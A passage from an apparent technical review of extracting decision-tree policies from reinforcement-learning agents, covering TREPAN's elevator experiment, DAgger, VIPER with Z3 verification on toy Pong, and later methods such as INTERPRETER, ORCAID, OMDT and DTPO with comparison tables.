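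The states that TREPAN made up as queries may also have been a problem. There were enough saved states to choose the tree's first test, but TREPAN could need made-up ones for the tests below it. Because it drew each feature separately, a made-up state might place the car at the highest floor with a waiting passenger even though a button on a higher floor had been lit for some time. Craven mentioned that the elevator simulator could possibly supply realistic states, but all the experiments in the thesis used the simple model that draws each feature separately.

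### Disagreements between near-equal actions

The tree and the network disagreed in a tenth of states. Craven plotted the network's Q-value for "continue" against its Q-value for "stop" in a random sample of test states with downward traffic. In most of the sampled states where the tree and the network disagreed, the two Q-values were nearly equal. When one action had a clearly higher Q-value, the tree nearly always chose that action too.

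Most of the disagreements were therefore about choices that hardly mattered by the network's estimate, so the 89.4% fidelity probably makes the tree look worse than it is. TREPAN's growth formula also counts every disagreement equally, so it may add nodes to separate states where either action would work. Later methods for agents instead weight each state by the gap between its Q-values.

Craven proposed a different remedy, describing the network with three classes labeled "stop", "continue" and "either". A tree with these labels would show where the network has no strong preference and would not have to imitate its arbitrary choices there. The thesis does not report a trial of this idea. Trying it would require deciding how close two Q-values must be to count as "either", and a tree meant to run the elevators would still need a rule for choosing an action in those states.

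The plot is good evidence that the tree captured the network's strong preferences, but it does not measure how much the disagreements would harm performance. The Q-values are the network's estimates, so if the network wrongly rated two actions as equal, a disagreement over them would look harmless. Each Q-value is also calculated as if the car will choose the best action at every later decision. The gap between two Q-values therefore reflects the effect of a single departure from the network's choices, whereas a tree controlling the car would depart from them repeatedly.

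### The tree never ran the elevators

Craven does not report any run in which the tree chose the actions. He could have tested this, because Crites and Barto had shared their simulator along with the network. They had also published the network's waiting times under all three traffic patterns, so it would have been easy to compare the tree's waiting times with the network's.

Without that run, the experiment only tests classification, because the network visited all the saved states and the tree just had to predict what the network had done in them. Changing the traffic brought different passengers, but the network still controlled the cars. If the tree had taken over, the first stop that the network would not have made would have changed where the car was, who was still waiting and what the other three cars faced. With the tree running all four cars, these effects could have added up. But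 most of the disputed choices were fairly evenly balanced, so the effects could also have been negligible, and the data don't show which would have happened.

Craven did test the consequences of disagreement in another task, where a tree was extracted from a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree matched the network's up-or-down predictions on only about 80% of days, yet trading on its predictions over 216 test days produced a profit curve very close to the network's. Many of the network's predictions were near zero, and Craven's explanation is that the tree mostly missed small fluctuations but got the large movements right. This supports the benign reading of the elevator result, that the disagreements mattered little. But the simulated trades did not affect the exchange rate, so the tree and the network faced the same conditions throughout,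 whereas an elevator controller's decisions change the situations it faces later.

A surrogate can also agree closely with its network yet perform worse. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied simple surrogates for networks that predict numbers. Some matched their network closely but lost the improvement in prediction that had made the network worth using. In several cases, the surrogate predicted less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

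A mathematical guarantee of fidelity would not have been enough either, although Craven listed the lack of strong guarantees among TREPAN's limitations. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) provides such a guarantee for TREPAC, a later algorithm that also queries a black box. If the tree makes few enough errors on a large enough random sample, its fidelity is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

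The guarantee can require many labelled examples. In one example from Ozaki and colleagues, language models choose "he" or "she" in sentences about people with various occupations. A tree with three tests and up to ten training errors needs 277 labelled sentences for 90% confidence that its fidelity is at least 80%, and only 360 different sentences are possible. The guarantee also holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the sample. TREPAN's sampling at each node changes that distribution, so Ozaki and colleagues left it to future work. A tree extracted from an agent also changes the distribution once it starts choosing the actions.

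The problem disappears if the tree matches its teacher on every possible input, because it then acts like the teacher in every state it reaches. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that compiles a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, into one equivalent tree. Craven designed TREPAN assuming that, for many neural networks, no tree small enough to read can match the network on every input.

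## Copying an agent that acts in sequence, 2011 to 2018

A tree that cannot match its teacher on every input will eventually choose a different action and reach states missing from its training data. Suppose a tree copies a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network keeps the pole nearly upright, so its recorded states include almost no steep angles. After one wrong push, the pole may lean at an angle for which the tree has no examples of how to recover. The tree may therefore drop the pole even if it agreed with the network on 99.9% of the recorded states.

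### How fast errors build up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which appeared at a conference the following year, start from a bound on this damage. A task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. If a learner disagrees with its teacher in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits, then

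J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the chance that the learner makes a first mistake, which is at most Tε over T steps. The other arises because nothing is known about how the learner will behave after that mistake, so it may incur the full cost at each of up to T remaining steps. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows 40 units of extra cost. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the learner would average 0.2 mistakes per episode.

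Learners often make fewer mistakes on real tasks than the bound allows, but on some tasks they make nearly as many. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner trains with the correct previous output as its input but must later use its own. For a training error rate of 1% and a sequence of 100 outputs, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, rather than the single mistake that the error rate might suggest.

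### DAgger

Collecting more of the teacher's games does not fix this, because the teacher rarely gets into the situations the learner needs to learn about. In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues proposed, the learner gets into those situations itself, and the teacher then shows what to do in them.

In DAgger's first round, the teacher performs the task and the learner trains on its choices. In each later round, the learner performs the task, and the teacher labels every state the learner reached with the action the teacher would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled states to the earlier ones and trains a new learner on the whole pool. After the last round, it keeps whichever learner did best in validation. The teacher can also take over for some steps in the early rounds, so that a poor first learner doesn't fill the pool with states that a better one would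 never reach.

A trained network suits this arrangement better than a human does. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, points out that labelling every state takes a human expert a lot of effort, whereas a network can easily label millions of states.

The guarantee for DAgger is

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a term that does not grow with T. Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy of the permitted kind achieves on the states from all N rounds. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u may be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns.

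Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, using simple linear models as learners. In one, a kart-racing game, a human steered around a track floating in space. With plain copying, more laps from the human did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were so alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner never fell off.

The second game was Super Mario Bros., and the teacher was a planner that could simulate the exact consequences of its actions. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its examples didn't show what to do when pressed against one. The plain copy often ended up in that position and stayed there. Learners trained with DAgger reached the same positions, but they got the planner's advice there and learned to escape. The best one travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, so it still usually fell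 short of the end.

Later theory has both supported and qualified the case for DAgger. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can beat quadratic growth, even if it can query the teacher during training. DAgger's better bound depends on u being small. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying of a deterministic teacher can also achieve linear growth, provided the learner minimises the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | s) for each recorded action, and uses one policy throughout the episode.

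Their main result also assumes that the learner's class of policies contains the teacher, but a class of small trees almost never contains a neural network. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the error that remains for this reason misspecification error, and neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. DAgger has the same problem, because its guarantee is weak when ε_N is large. A tree with few leaves will inevitably make some mistakes, and which mistakes it makes matters a great deal.

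### Critical states

DAgger treats all mistakes alike. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrated the danger with a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert steers straight ahead, which is very easy to imitate, so a learner that only maximises agreement with the expert could do well by driving off the cliff immediately.

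The AggreVaTe algorithm takes account of costs. It runs the learner up to a random moment, tries an action, lets the expert finish the task and records the total cost from that point. It then trains the next learner to choose actions with low recorded costs.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) brought the same concern to decision trees. It calls a state critical if failing to take the teacher's action there can forfeit all later reward. Craven's elevator network had already shown the opposite case, since most of its disagreements with the tree were over actions with nearly equal Q-values. Bastani and colleagues wanted the tree to use its nodes on states where the Q-values are far apart. They mainly wanted a controller small enough for a computer to prove its properties, and readability was secondary.

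### VIPER step by step

Their algorithm is called VIPER. It starts from a loss that measures how much a policy π gives up by its choice in state s:

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

V and Q are the teacher's values, so the loss is the teacher's expected return from s minus the expected return if π chose the action at s and the teacher chose all the later ones. If the tree picks the teacher's action, the loss is zero. Picking the worse of two actions gives a loss of 0.01 if their Q-values are 0.50 and 0.49, and 1.70 if they are 0.90 and −0.80.

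This loss depends on which wrong action the tree picks. VIPER simplifies it to a weight that depends only on the state and assumes the worst:

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).

The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty pool of data, and use the teacher as the first policy.
2. Run the current policy for M episodes. Record every state it visits, together with the action the teacher would take there.
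3. Add these pairs to the pool.
4. Draw a new training set from the pool, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to w(s).
5. Grow a tree on this training set with CART. This tree becomes the current policy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N rounds, and return the tree that did best in cross-validation.

Steps 2 and 3 come from DAgger, and step 4 is new. Suppose the pool holds 90 states with a weight of 0.1 each and 10 critical states with a weight of 1.7 each. The two groups have total weights of 9 and 17, so the critical states make up about 65% of the new training set on average. CART needs no modification, because a mistake on a repeated state counts once for each time the state appears.

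Step 6 is necessary because the trees do not improve steadily from round to round. An independent reproduction with the same title as the original, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose the tree with the highest average return. It also passed the weights directly to scikit-learn's tree learner, which has the same effect as resampling but without the randomness.

### What the theory guarantees

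The loss has a useful exact property. Let ℓ(π) be the average loss per step over the states that π itself visits, and let J now be the negative of the expected return. Bastani and colleagues prove that

T × ℓ(π) = J(π) − J(teacher).

The losses along the tree's own path add up to exactly the return the tree gives up. Suppose the teacher would earn a return of 10 from the start of a task with no randomness. The tree's third action lowers the total return the teacher could still achieve to 9, and its eighth lowers it to 6. If no other action lowers it, the tree finishes with 6.

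The main theorem turns this into a guarantee about training. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the policies from the N rounds satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε_N + Õ(1),

where the last term grows at most logarithmically and ε_N is now the lowest average weighted error. The factor u from DAgger's bound has gone, but only because the weights inside ε_N have absorbed it. If a policy gets the critical states right, ε_N stays small and the lost return grows in proportion to T. DAgger's bound multiplies every error by the worst possible cost, wherever the error occurs.

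The theorem covers Q-DAgger, a more general algorithm whose learner must minimise a convex loss, meaning one where every local minimum is also a global minimum. It does not strictly apply to VIPER, because the loss of a decision tree isn't convex and CART is greedy. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their use of CART as a heuristic. The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of the number of steps in the task. That square is 40,000 for a 200-step task, while their largest reported experiment with VIPER used 80 rounds. The theory gives a good reason to weight the states, but it does not guarantee that any particular tree will perform well.

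An exact certificate is possible for small problems. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) extracted ordered lists of logical rules, instead of trees, from a network that had to find a key and open a door. The task has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to check exhaustively. A worst-case bound that counts disagreements is useless here because, at a discount of 0.99, disagreement in just 1% of states, weighted by how often the teacher visits them, makes the bound as large as the greatest possible loss. Garrido-Merchán instead added up the loss from each disagreement, which made the certificate tighter by a median factor of about 13,700.

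### One error against nine

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which judging policies by their number of errors favours the wrong one. With T = 30 and their constant α = 0.5, the example has 19 positions in a row, numbered −9 to 9, and the agent starts at 0. A step down from position −8 leads to a prize of 30, and position 9 holds a prize of 29.5. The episode ends when the agent reaches either prize or walks off the left end, which earns nothing.

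The teacher walks left to position −8 and steps down for the full 30. Suppose the learner has only two policies to choose from, "always go left" and "always go right".

| Measure | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the teacher in the 10 steps before the end | 1 | 9 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| Average loss ℓ over 30 steps | 1 | 0.017 |

"Always left" agrees with the teacher at every position it visits except −8, where it walks past the prize. "Always right" disagrees at every position from 0 to 8 but loses only half a point. "Always left" would therefore do better on DAgger's error count, even though its loss ℓ is 60 times that of "always right".

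The example is less favourable to the weight w that VIPER actually uses. In the published version, an agent that tries an unavailable action, such as stepping down from position 0, goes straight to the end and earns nothing. The worst action is then equally bad at every position from −8 to 8, so each of these positions gets a weight of 30. "Always left" again has the lower weighted error, 30 against 270. If the minimum in w covers only available actions, the weights become 30 at position −8, 0.5 at position 8 and 0 at the others, and the better policy has a much lower weighted error.

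This is a weakness of the weight, because a state can have one terrible action that no reasonable tree would choose. If the Q-values are 10, 9.9 and 0, confusing the first two actions lowers the value by only 0.1, but VIPER weights the mistake by 10. For the same reason, it would be sensible to exclude illegal moves when taking the minimum Q-value in board games.

### Results on control tasks

The largest comparison used the Atari game Pong, in which the first player to score 21 points wins. The teacher was a deep Q-network that took the screen image as input, while the tree received the position and motion of the ball and of its own paddle. Bastani and colleagues call this input seven-dimensional, although they list eight quantities. They ran VIPER for 80 rounds of 10 games and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

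| Average score (out of 21) | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Weighting reduced the number of nodes about fourfold at a score of 0, where the tree breaks even with its opponent, and tenfold or more at the higher scores. A tree of 769 nodes is still far too large for a person to take in. Going from 20 points to 21 made VIPER's tree six times as large, so most of the perfect tree deals with a small part of the game.

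Tree sizes varied widely on other tasks. On cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, a tree with one test and two leaves reached the maximum return of 200. On toy Pong, a one-player version with a wall in place of the opponent, a 31-node tree kept the ball in play for all 250 steps. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot whose actions are continuous numbers, VIPER's regression tree had 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

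Continuous actions make copying harder in general. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a copy's errors in this setting can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Their main result concerns smooth policies that learn only from the teacher's own runs, so it doesn't directly cover a regression tree, whose output jumps at each threshold, or a method that queries the teacher.

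VIPER has done less well in later comparisons. In *DiPRL* (2026), it matched its teacher on cart-pole but scored 0.55 against 0.97 on a key-and-door task and 164 against 283 on landing a simulated spacecraft. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) found that size-limited VIPER trees can waste leaves on states that the tree's own policy never reaches.

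Bastani and colleagues report returns and tree sizes, but not how often the trees agreed with their teachers, so their results don't show how well the trees explain the networks. On cart-pole, a tree with a single test can balance the pole perfectly, but the network may have learned a much more complicated policy that earns the same return.

### Proving that a tree never loses

The small trees made proofs practical. In toy Pong, the ball bounces around a box 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that whenever the ball starts in the upper half, it returns there within 40 steps, which would mean it never gets past the paddle.

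Each leaf of the tree gives one action for a region bounded by thresholds, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces. The states therefore divide into a finite number of regions, and within each one the next state is a linear function of the current state. Forty steps of play can be written as a long formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". A standard program called Z3 then searches for a starting state that violates the claim. If none exists, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many starting states.

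Z3 found that the paddle can oscillate from side to side and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The tree had played perfectly in testing.

Bastani and colleagues examined the failure by hand and found two ways to fix it. The first was to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in a region where the tree had taken a clearly poor one. The second was to make the paddle one unit longer and leave the tree unchanged. After either change, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the controller never loses.

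The independent reproduction found an error in the published formula, which joins the rules for the different regions with "or". Each rule has the form "if the state is in this region, then the next state is as follows", so it is trivially true for any state outside that region. Joined with "or", the rules therefore allow any next state. They have to be joined with "and". With that correction, the method worked on a larger tree in about 38 seconds.

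The proof applies only to the tree, not to the network it was trained to copy. The network did not fail in the case where the tree failed, so the copying introduced the flaw. Someone using the tree to look for the network's weaknesses would have found one that the network didn't have. A network can also have weaknesses that its tree lacks, and Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network failed from some other starting state. To extend the proof to the network, they would have had to show that it agrees with the tree in every relevant state, which requires analysing the network itself.

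In a second cart-pole experiment, Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its goal instead of merely keeping the pole up. Neither the network nor the tree that copied it was stable, although both had earned a perfect return. The researchers then trained a new tree on a conventional controller calculated from the equations of motion, and proved that this tree was stable in a small region around the goal. The new tree is a good controller, but it does not explain the neural network.

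These proofs also need equations for how the environment behaves. Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong, so they could only check robustness there, which is how far a state can shift before the chosen action changes. Checking the tree took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. Checking a comparable neural network with a verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished for the fifth after an hour.

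### Teachers without Q-values

Many agents have no Q-function to supply the weights. Policy-gradient methods, for example, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. For such teachers, VIPER uses

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s).

The justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to e^Q(s,a), so the log-probability equals the Q-value minus a constant for the state. The weight is a difference between two values, so the constant cancels. If the teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, the weight is log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. If both have a probability of 0.5, the weight is zero.

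For an agent trained in another way, log-probabilities measure confidence and may not measure how much reward a wrong action would lose. An agent with two equally good routes may, by chance, learn to choose one of them with a probability of 0.99. The weight would then be about 4.6, although the choice doesn't affect the reward.

Another possible weight is the margin between the log-probabilities of the two most likely actions. If three actions have probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, this margin is zero, while VIPER's original weight is 3.9. Weighting by the margin avoids wasted effort on choices between two good actions, but it can also give too little weight to a state where the third action would be disastrous.

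A planner such as AlphaZero could supply something closer to real Q-values, although this is an inference from how the methods work and Bastani and colleagues did not test it. AlphaZero's search already stores an average evaluation Q(s, a) for each move it has tried, and the gap between these averages could serve as the weight. A gap between the two or three most visited moves would be more reliable than one measured from the worst move, because the search quickly abandons bad moves and may visit one only once. Labeling would also take more computation, since each state that the tree reaches would need its own search, with 800 simulations at AlphaZero's training setting. In a two-player game, each value also depends on the opponent assumed, a complication that grows in MAVIPER, a later extension of VIPER to several agents.

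A more serious problem is that a planner's values assume that the planner, not the learner, will make the later moves. Ross and Bagnell illustrated the general problem with two roads to the same goal, a short one between cliffs and a long, safe one. The short road has a lower cost for the expert, so a learner that follows the expert's costs will take it. If the learner cannot steer well enough to stay on the road, it will eventually fall, even though it could have managed the long one.

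The same could happen to a tree that copies a chess planner's rook sacrifice. The large gap in search value between the sacrifice and every other move would give the position a high weight, so the tree would learn to give up the rook. It would then have to find the follow-up moves without searching. If it couldn't, it would have done better to learn a quieter move with a lower search value.

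## Richer trees and trees trained directly on the task, 2018 to 2026

VIPER's half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to hold in mind. A reader can trace one decision through it in perhaps a dozen comparisons, but learns very little about the policy as a whole. Some researchers have responded by changing the form of the tree so that each test or leaf can express more. Others have trained a small tree directly on the task instead of copying another policy.

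Trees are large partly because each test uses only one feature. Suppose a paddle should move right whenever the ball is to its right, and the ball and paddle can each be in any of 16 positions. The rule is "ball − paddle > 0". A tree that tests one position at a time has to approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase and needs at least 31 leaves to get every case right, while a tree that can test the difference needs only two.

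### Slanted splits

A slanted (or "oblique") split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ b.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, kept such splits readable by allowing only the difference between two features. Their method, INTERPRETER, adds every pairwise difference to the data as an extra feature and runs ordinary CART. Many of the resulting tests have an obvious meaning, such as distance (the player's position minus the ball's) or speed (the player's position minus its previous position).

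The number of differences grows quickly with the number of features. The Atari game Seaquest has 172 object features, which give 14,706 pairs. Removing the features that never change leaves 54, with 1,431 pairs. Without this step, the program ran out of memory on the games with the most features.

With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, while no tree limited to single-feature tests came close at the sizes tested. The slanted trees failed to control two simulated robots, a walker and a hopper. Kohler and colleagues also compared VIPER's weighting of critical states with plain DAgger on Pong and found about the same return for a given number of nodes, whereas Bastani and colleagues had reported that weighting made trees at least four times smaller. The benefit of weighting seems to depend on the setup, and the difference might come from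 the slanted tests, poorly estimated Q-values, or a limit on leaves instead of depth.

Allowing a weight on every feature makes each test more powerful but much harder to read. Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues (2024), in *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test*, used such tests on a real machine, a motorised cart that has to swing up a rod and balance it. Their teacher, a deep Q-network, had an average return of 7,139. Trees trained only on the teacher's episodes rarely got the rod upright. After seven rounds of a procedure like DAgger, the best of that round's ten trees averaged 7,595. Its lead over the teacher may be luck, because each tree was tested on only five episodes and this one was picked as the best of ten.

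The tree has 497 tests, each with four weights and a threshold. Including the leaves, it contains nearly 3,000 numbers, about 36% fewer than the neural network. This reduction is useful for a small controller, but the tree is still too large for anyone to read.

A person can also choose the slant. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) gave a tree for balancing a pole one extra feature,

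urgency = angle + K × angular velocity,

where the constant K sets how far ahead the feature looks. A tree of depth 7 then kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. But the tree could apply only a fixed set of forces, one per leaf. It switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right where the teacher had varied its force smoothly, and such switching wears out real machinery.

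### Linear models at the leaves

A leaf can hold a formula instead of a constant. Suppose the teacher's action is a = 2x, with x between 0 and 1. A tree needs 20 constant leaves to stay within 0.05 of the teacher's action everywhere, while a single leaf containing the formula matches it exactly.

In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) combined linear leaves with slanted splits. To choose a split, their program tries many boundaries that pass through randomly chosen states. For each boundary, it fits a linear formula on either side. It keeps the boundary with the smallest squared error, refining it if the error is still too large. It then drops features that barely matter and merges neighbouring leaves when one formula can serve both.

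One example is Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb a hill. ORCAID reduced the policy to two formulas. In one region of states the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4, and everywhere else it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the car's position and v its velocity, both rescaled. These two rules performed as well as the network.

Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's models earned at least as much reward as ordinary trees. They were also much smaller, except on the half-cheetah task, where they earned considerably more reward. But reading them takes more arithmetic. An ordinary leaf contains an action, while a linear leaf contains a formula whose result depends on the state, and the reader also has to calculate whether the slanted conditions leading to that leaf hold.

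The evidence that people would find these trees easier to read is indirect. Six language models rated the surrogates on 15 questions. All six favored ORCAID over ordinary trees on seven tasks, and they split evenly on the other two. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left testing with people to future work.

### Soft splits

An ordinary split sends every state entirely left or entirely right. A soft split sends it both ways in proportion, with

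p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w·s − b))),

where β sets how sharp the split is. The output is an average over all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Suppose a tree with one soft split sends a state right with probability 0.7. The left leaf gives "push left" a probability of 0.9 and the right leaf gives it 0.2. The tree's answer is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

A small change in a weight now produces a small change in the output, so gradient methods can train the whole tree at once, as they train a neural network. But no single path through the tree explains an action any longer, because every leaf contributes to every decision. Silva and colleagues therefore converted their trained soft trees into ordinary ones, with one feature per test and one action per leaf, in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019).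 They showed the converted trees to 15 people and asked them to predict a policy's actions.

The conversion can ruin the policy. If a split relies almost equally on a pole's angle and its velocity, keeping only the angle discards about half of what the split learned. Vos and Verwer tried this method on small tasks of their own and left it out of their comparison because the trees did no better than random play.

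### When copying is the wrong aim

Changing the form of a tree makes it easier to fit the teacher's choices, but the best small tree may not resemble the teacher at all. Vos and Verwer illustrate this with Frozen Lake, a slippery grid on which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. On a 12 × 12 grid, the optimal policy often passes through the right-hand side. VIPER's eight-leaf tree used some of its leaves to copy the teacher's actions there, although the tree's own policy never reaches that area. Too few leaves remained to avoid the holes on the left.

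On a scale where random play scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19, while another tree with at most eight leaves scored 0.68. VIPER had enough data and computing time, but the policy it was imitating needs more leaves than its tree had.

### Training a tree without a teacher

The simplest alternative is to grow the tree during reinforcement learning. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) adds a split only when the estimated gain in the policy's future reward is large enough. The method is still greedy, like CART.

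*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) made testing features part of the task. The agent sees only a lower and an upper bound for each feature of the state, and these start as wide as possible. At each step it either tests whether a feature exceeds some value or takes an action from the original task. A test narrows the bounds and incurs a small fixed penalty. An action from the original task earns the usual reward and resets the bounds.

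Suppose a pole's angle, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is 0.3. The agent first tests whether the angle exceeds 0.5. It does not, so the bounds on the angle become 0 and 0.5. The agent then tests whether the angle exceeds 0.25. It does, so the bounds become 0.25 and 0.5, and the agent pushes left. Its policy chose this action using only the results of the two tests, as a decision tree would.

To read off the tree, Topin and colleagues start with the widest bounds and check what the policy chooses. A question becomes an internal node, and they repeat the check for both possible answers, while a real action becomes a leaf. A neural network can learn the policy, and the finished tree reproduces the policy's behaviour exactly. The penalty keeps paths short because another question is worthwhile only if it raises the expected return by more than the penalty.

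Vos and Verwer went further and searched for the best possible tree of a given size. Their method, OMDT, treats the task as one large optimisation problem. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The program maximises

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

subject to a balance condition for every state,

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum covers every way of arriving there. Yes-or-no variables choose the test at each node and the action at each leaf. Further constraints set x(s, a) to zero unless the tree takes action a in state s. As the solver improves its tree, it also calculates an upper limit on the return of any tree of that size. When the two meet, it has proved that no better tree exists.

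Vos and Verwer gave OMDT and VIPER up to two hours for each of 13 tasks, with trees of depth 3. OMDT scored higher on eight tasks, tied on three and scored lower on two. It proved its tree optimal on seven. The table shows six of the tasks, on the same scale as before.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
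| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Not all of these gaps are evidence against copying. XOR is a version of the two-switch problem, in which testing either feature alone gains nothing. OMDT's perfect score shows that a small tree can match the teacher on this problem, so VIPER probably fails because CART chooses splits greedily, and a better tree learner might have copied the teacher well. Frozen Lake is stronger evidence against copying, because no tree of depth 3 can reproduce the optimal policy on the larger grids.

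Exact optimisation becomes impractical even for a game as small as tic-tac-toe. OMDT needs a complete description of the task, with separate constraints for every state, which came to 218,175 constraints for this game. After two hours, the solver's result was still well behind VIPER's. A tree of depth 3 also has at most eight leaves, so it can select at most eight of the nine squares. Trees that evaluate a position together with a candidate move avoid this limit.

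### Improving a tree by policy gradient

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a full description of the task with DTPO, an algorithm that learns by playing.

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Play 10,000 steps and estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average.
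3. For each state visited, calculate new target probabilities, raising those of actions with a positive advantage and lowering the others.
4. Fit a new regression tree to these targets, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
5. Repeat for 1,500 rounds. Every tenth round, make a copy in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and measure the copy's return.
6. Return the best of these copies.

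Suppose the first leaf gives "push left" a probability of 0.5. If pushing left worked well when the pole leaned left and badly when it leaned right, the targets rise above 0.5 for left-leaning poles and fall below 0.5 for right-leaning ones. The regression tree then splits on the pole's angle. The gradient changes only the targets, so the tree doesn't have to be differentiable. This avoids the loss in performance from converting a soft tree into a hard one, although rounding the leaf probabilities can still lower the return.

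Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, limiting each tree to 16 leaves. VIPER had the higher average return on ten tasks and DTPO on seven. The table also lists returns for the deep Q-network used as VIPER's teacher and for a network trained with PPO, the policy-gradient method on which DTPO is based.

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | Q-network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
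| Cart-pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In several tasks, which method won depended on which kind of reinforcement learning suited the task. VIPER lost on tiger and antelope because its teacher had learned a bad policy, and a good teacher might have reversed the result. Tic-tac-toe is much stronger evidence against copying, because the teacher was nearly perfect but its 16-leaf copy scored 0.67, while the directly trained tree scored 0.86.

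On the large Frozen Lake, the copy with up to 16 leaves almost matched its teacher, but the eight-leaf copy in the OMDT comparison had failed badly. The two experiments used different teachers, but the results suggest that copying fails mainly when the tree is much too small for the teacher's policy. When Vos and Verwer allowed 128 leaves, VIPER and DTPO performed about equally well.

The number of leaves a tree needs varies widely between tasks. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal play on cart-pole, eight on the smallest Frozen Lake and 16 on the pendulum. The cart-pole tree amounts roughly to "push towards the side on which the pole is leaning". Swinging the pole up from below took 64 leaves or more. A smaller swing-up tree was still partly readable. It first tested whether the cart was near either end of the track and, if so, usually moved it back towards the centre, with similar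 rules on both sides. For positions between the ends, it had too many tests to summarise.

### A better controller or an explanation

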